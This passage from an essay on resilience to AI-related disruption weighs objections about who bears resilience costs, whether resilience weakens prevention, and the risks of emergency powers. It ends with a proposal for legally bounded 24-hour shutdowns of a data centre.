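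Kapoor and colleagues also call for institutional reform. They disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and with those who treat existing organisations as fixed and try to keep AI from disrupting them. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, slow clinical trials may become the main obstacle to curing patients. Kapoor and colleagues would then ask how to make trials faster and more efficient, rather than just note the delay.

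The essay announces a new research organisation, STABL, and sets out its programme, so it mainly offers reasons rather than results. The neglect of resilience suggests that some cheap improvements remain, but it does not show that the next million pounds would do more good there than in making models safer.

### Who carries the burden

Political critics object that promoting resilience means expecting people to cope with dangers that others created. In 2013, the political theorist Jonathan Joseph argued that resilience fits a style of government that makes individuals responsible for their own protection while the state governs from a distance. The civil rights lawyer Tracie Washington put the objection more bluntly with "Stop calling me resilient", which appeared on posters in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina and the BP oil spill.

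The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Governing and negotiating trade-offs is key to resilience* also warns about cases in which the poorest and most vulnerable bear the greatest burden. *No amount of individual resilience can compensate for a system structurally tilted* (2026), an essay from Imagining the Digital Future, applies the objection to AI, saying that mass displacement of workers without social investment would be destabilising. Jackson's calculation cannot answer this objection because he deliberately leaves out how benefits and harms fall on different groups within a country.

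The best reply is that the people who act don't have to be the ones who pay. Only the staff of the invented dispatch service can switch to paper, so they have to prepare for it. The cloud provider could still pay for the cards and the training, through a levy or a term in its contract. The costs will be harder to divide where several parties share the blame, which is a reason to negotiate the division before an emergency.

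A second objection is that resilience gives people an excuse to neglect prevention. Some reduction is reasonable. If a better paper fallback cut the harm from each outage from £1 million to £300,000, the provider's second system would prevent only £240,000 of harm a year and would no longer be worth its £300,000 cost. A company abuses this when it cuts prevention because someone else has paid for the fallback and would bear the remaining harm. Regulators can limit this by keeping minimum standards for prevention and charging operators for the harm that remains.

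Linkov and colleagues report the ecologist Simon Levin's concern that resilience may also prolong undesirable parts of a system that would otherwise give way to something better. Robodebt was resilient in this sense, surviving years of complaints, adverse rulings and legal doubts. The remedy is to specify what deserves protection. Australians needed correct and timely benefit payments, and stopping the scheme served that need. The IRGC guidelines and Kapoor and colleagues both allow for this kind of change, but neither can make an institution reform.

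### Emergency powers

The objection is most serious when resilience becomes a reason to give a government exceptional powers. A government with the power to disconnect a rogue AI system could also use it to disconnect protesters. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. Emergency powers can also outlast their cause. The US national emergency over Iran, which President Carter declared in November 1979, was still in force more than 45 years later.

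Stronger emergency powers may not save lives. In a 2022 study of natural disasters, the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt found that, in disasters of similar severity, more people died where constitutions gave the executive more emergency powers. They also found more damage to human rights where an emergency was easier to declare. The first result surprised them, and they thought the most likely explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Countries differ in many other ways, so these findings are a reason for caution but don't prove that the constitutional provisions caused the harm.

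Supporters of emergency powers reply that a government without a lawful way to act quickly will improvise one. The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 has strong safeguards, including a vote in Parliament within seven days and an automatic end to emergency regulations after 30 days. In March 2020, ministers used public health law instead. The first lockdown in England took legal effect on 26 March, and the House of Commons did not vote to approve it until 4 May. Safeguards in one law are therefore of little use if ministers can use a different law to get the same powers.

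The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 that a legislature should need a larger majority each time it extends an emergency, rising in stages from a simple majority to 80 percent. A short emergency would then be easy to declare but difficult to make permanent. He was writing about terrorism, but the proposal also suits AI shutdowns, because officials may have to cut a connection before they know the cause and then have days to examine the evidence.

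The law could let a named official order an immediate 24-hour shutdown of the invented service's data centre and require an independent body to approve any extension. The official would have to keep the records used to make the decision and check that dispatchers could still use their telephones. If the government compensated the service for the 17,280 call-hours of delay the shutdown caused, ministers would bear some of the cost of a mistaken shutdown and have a reason to fund a better fallback beforehand.
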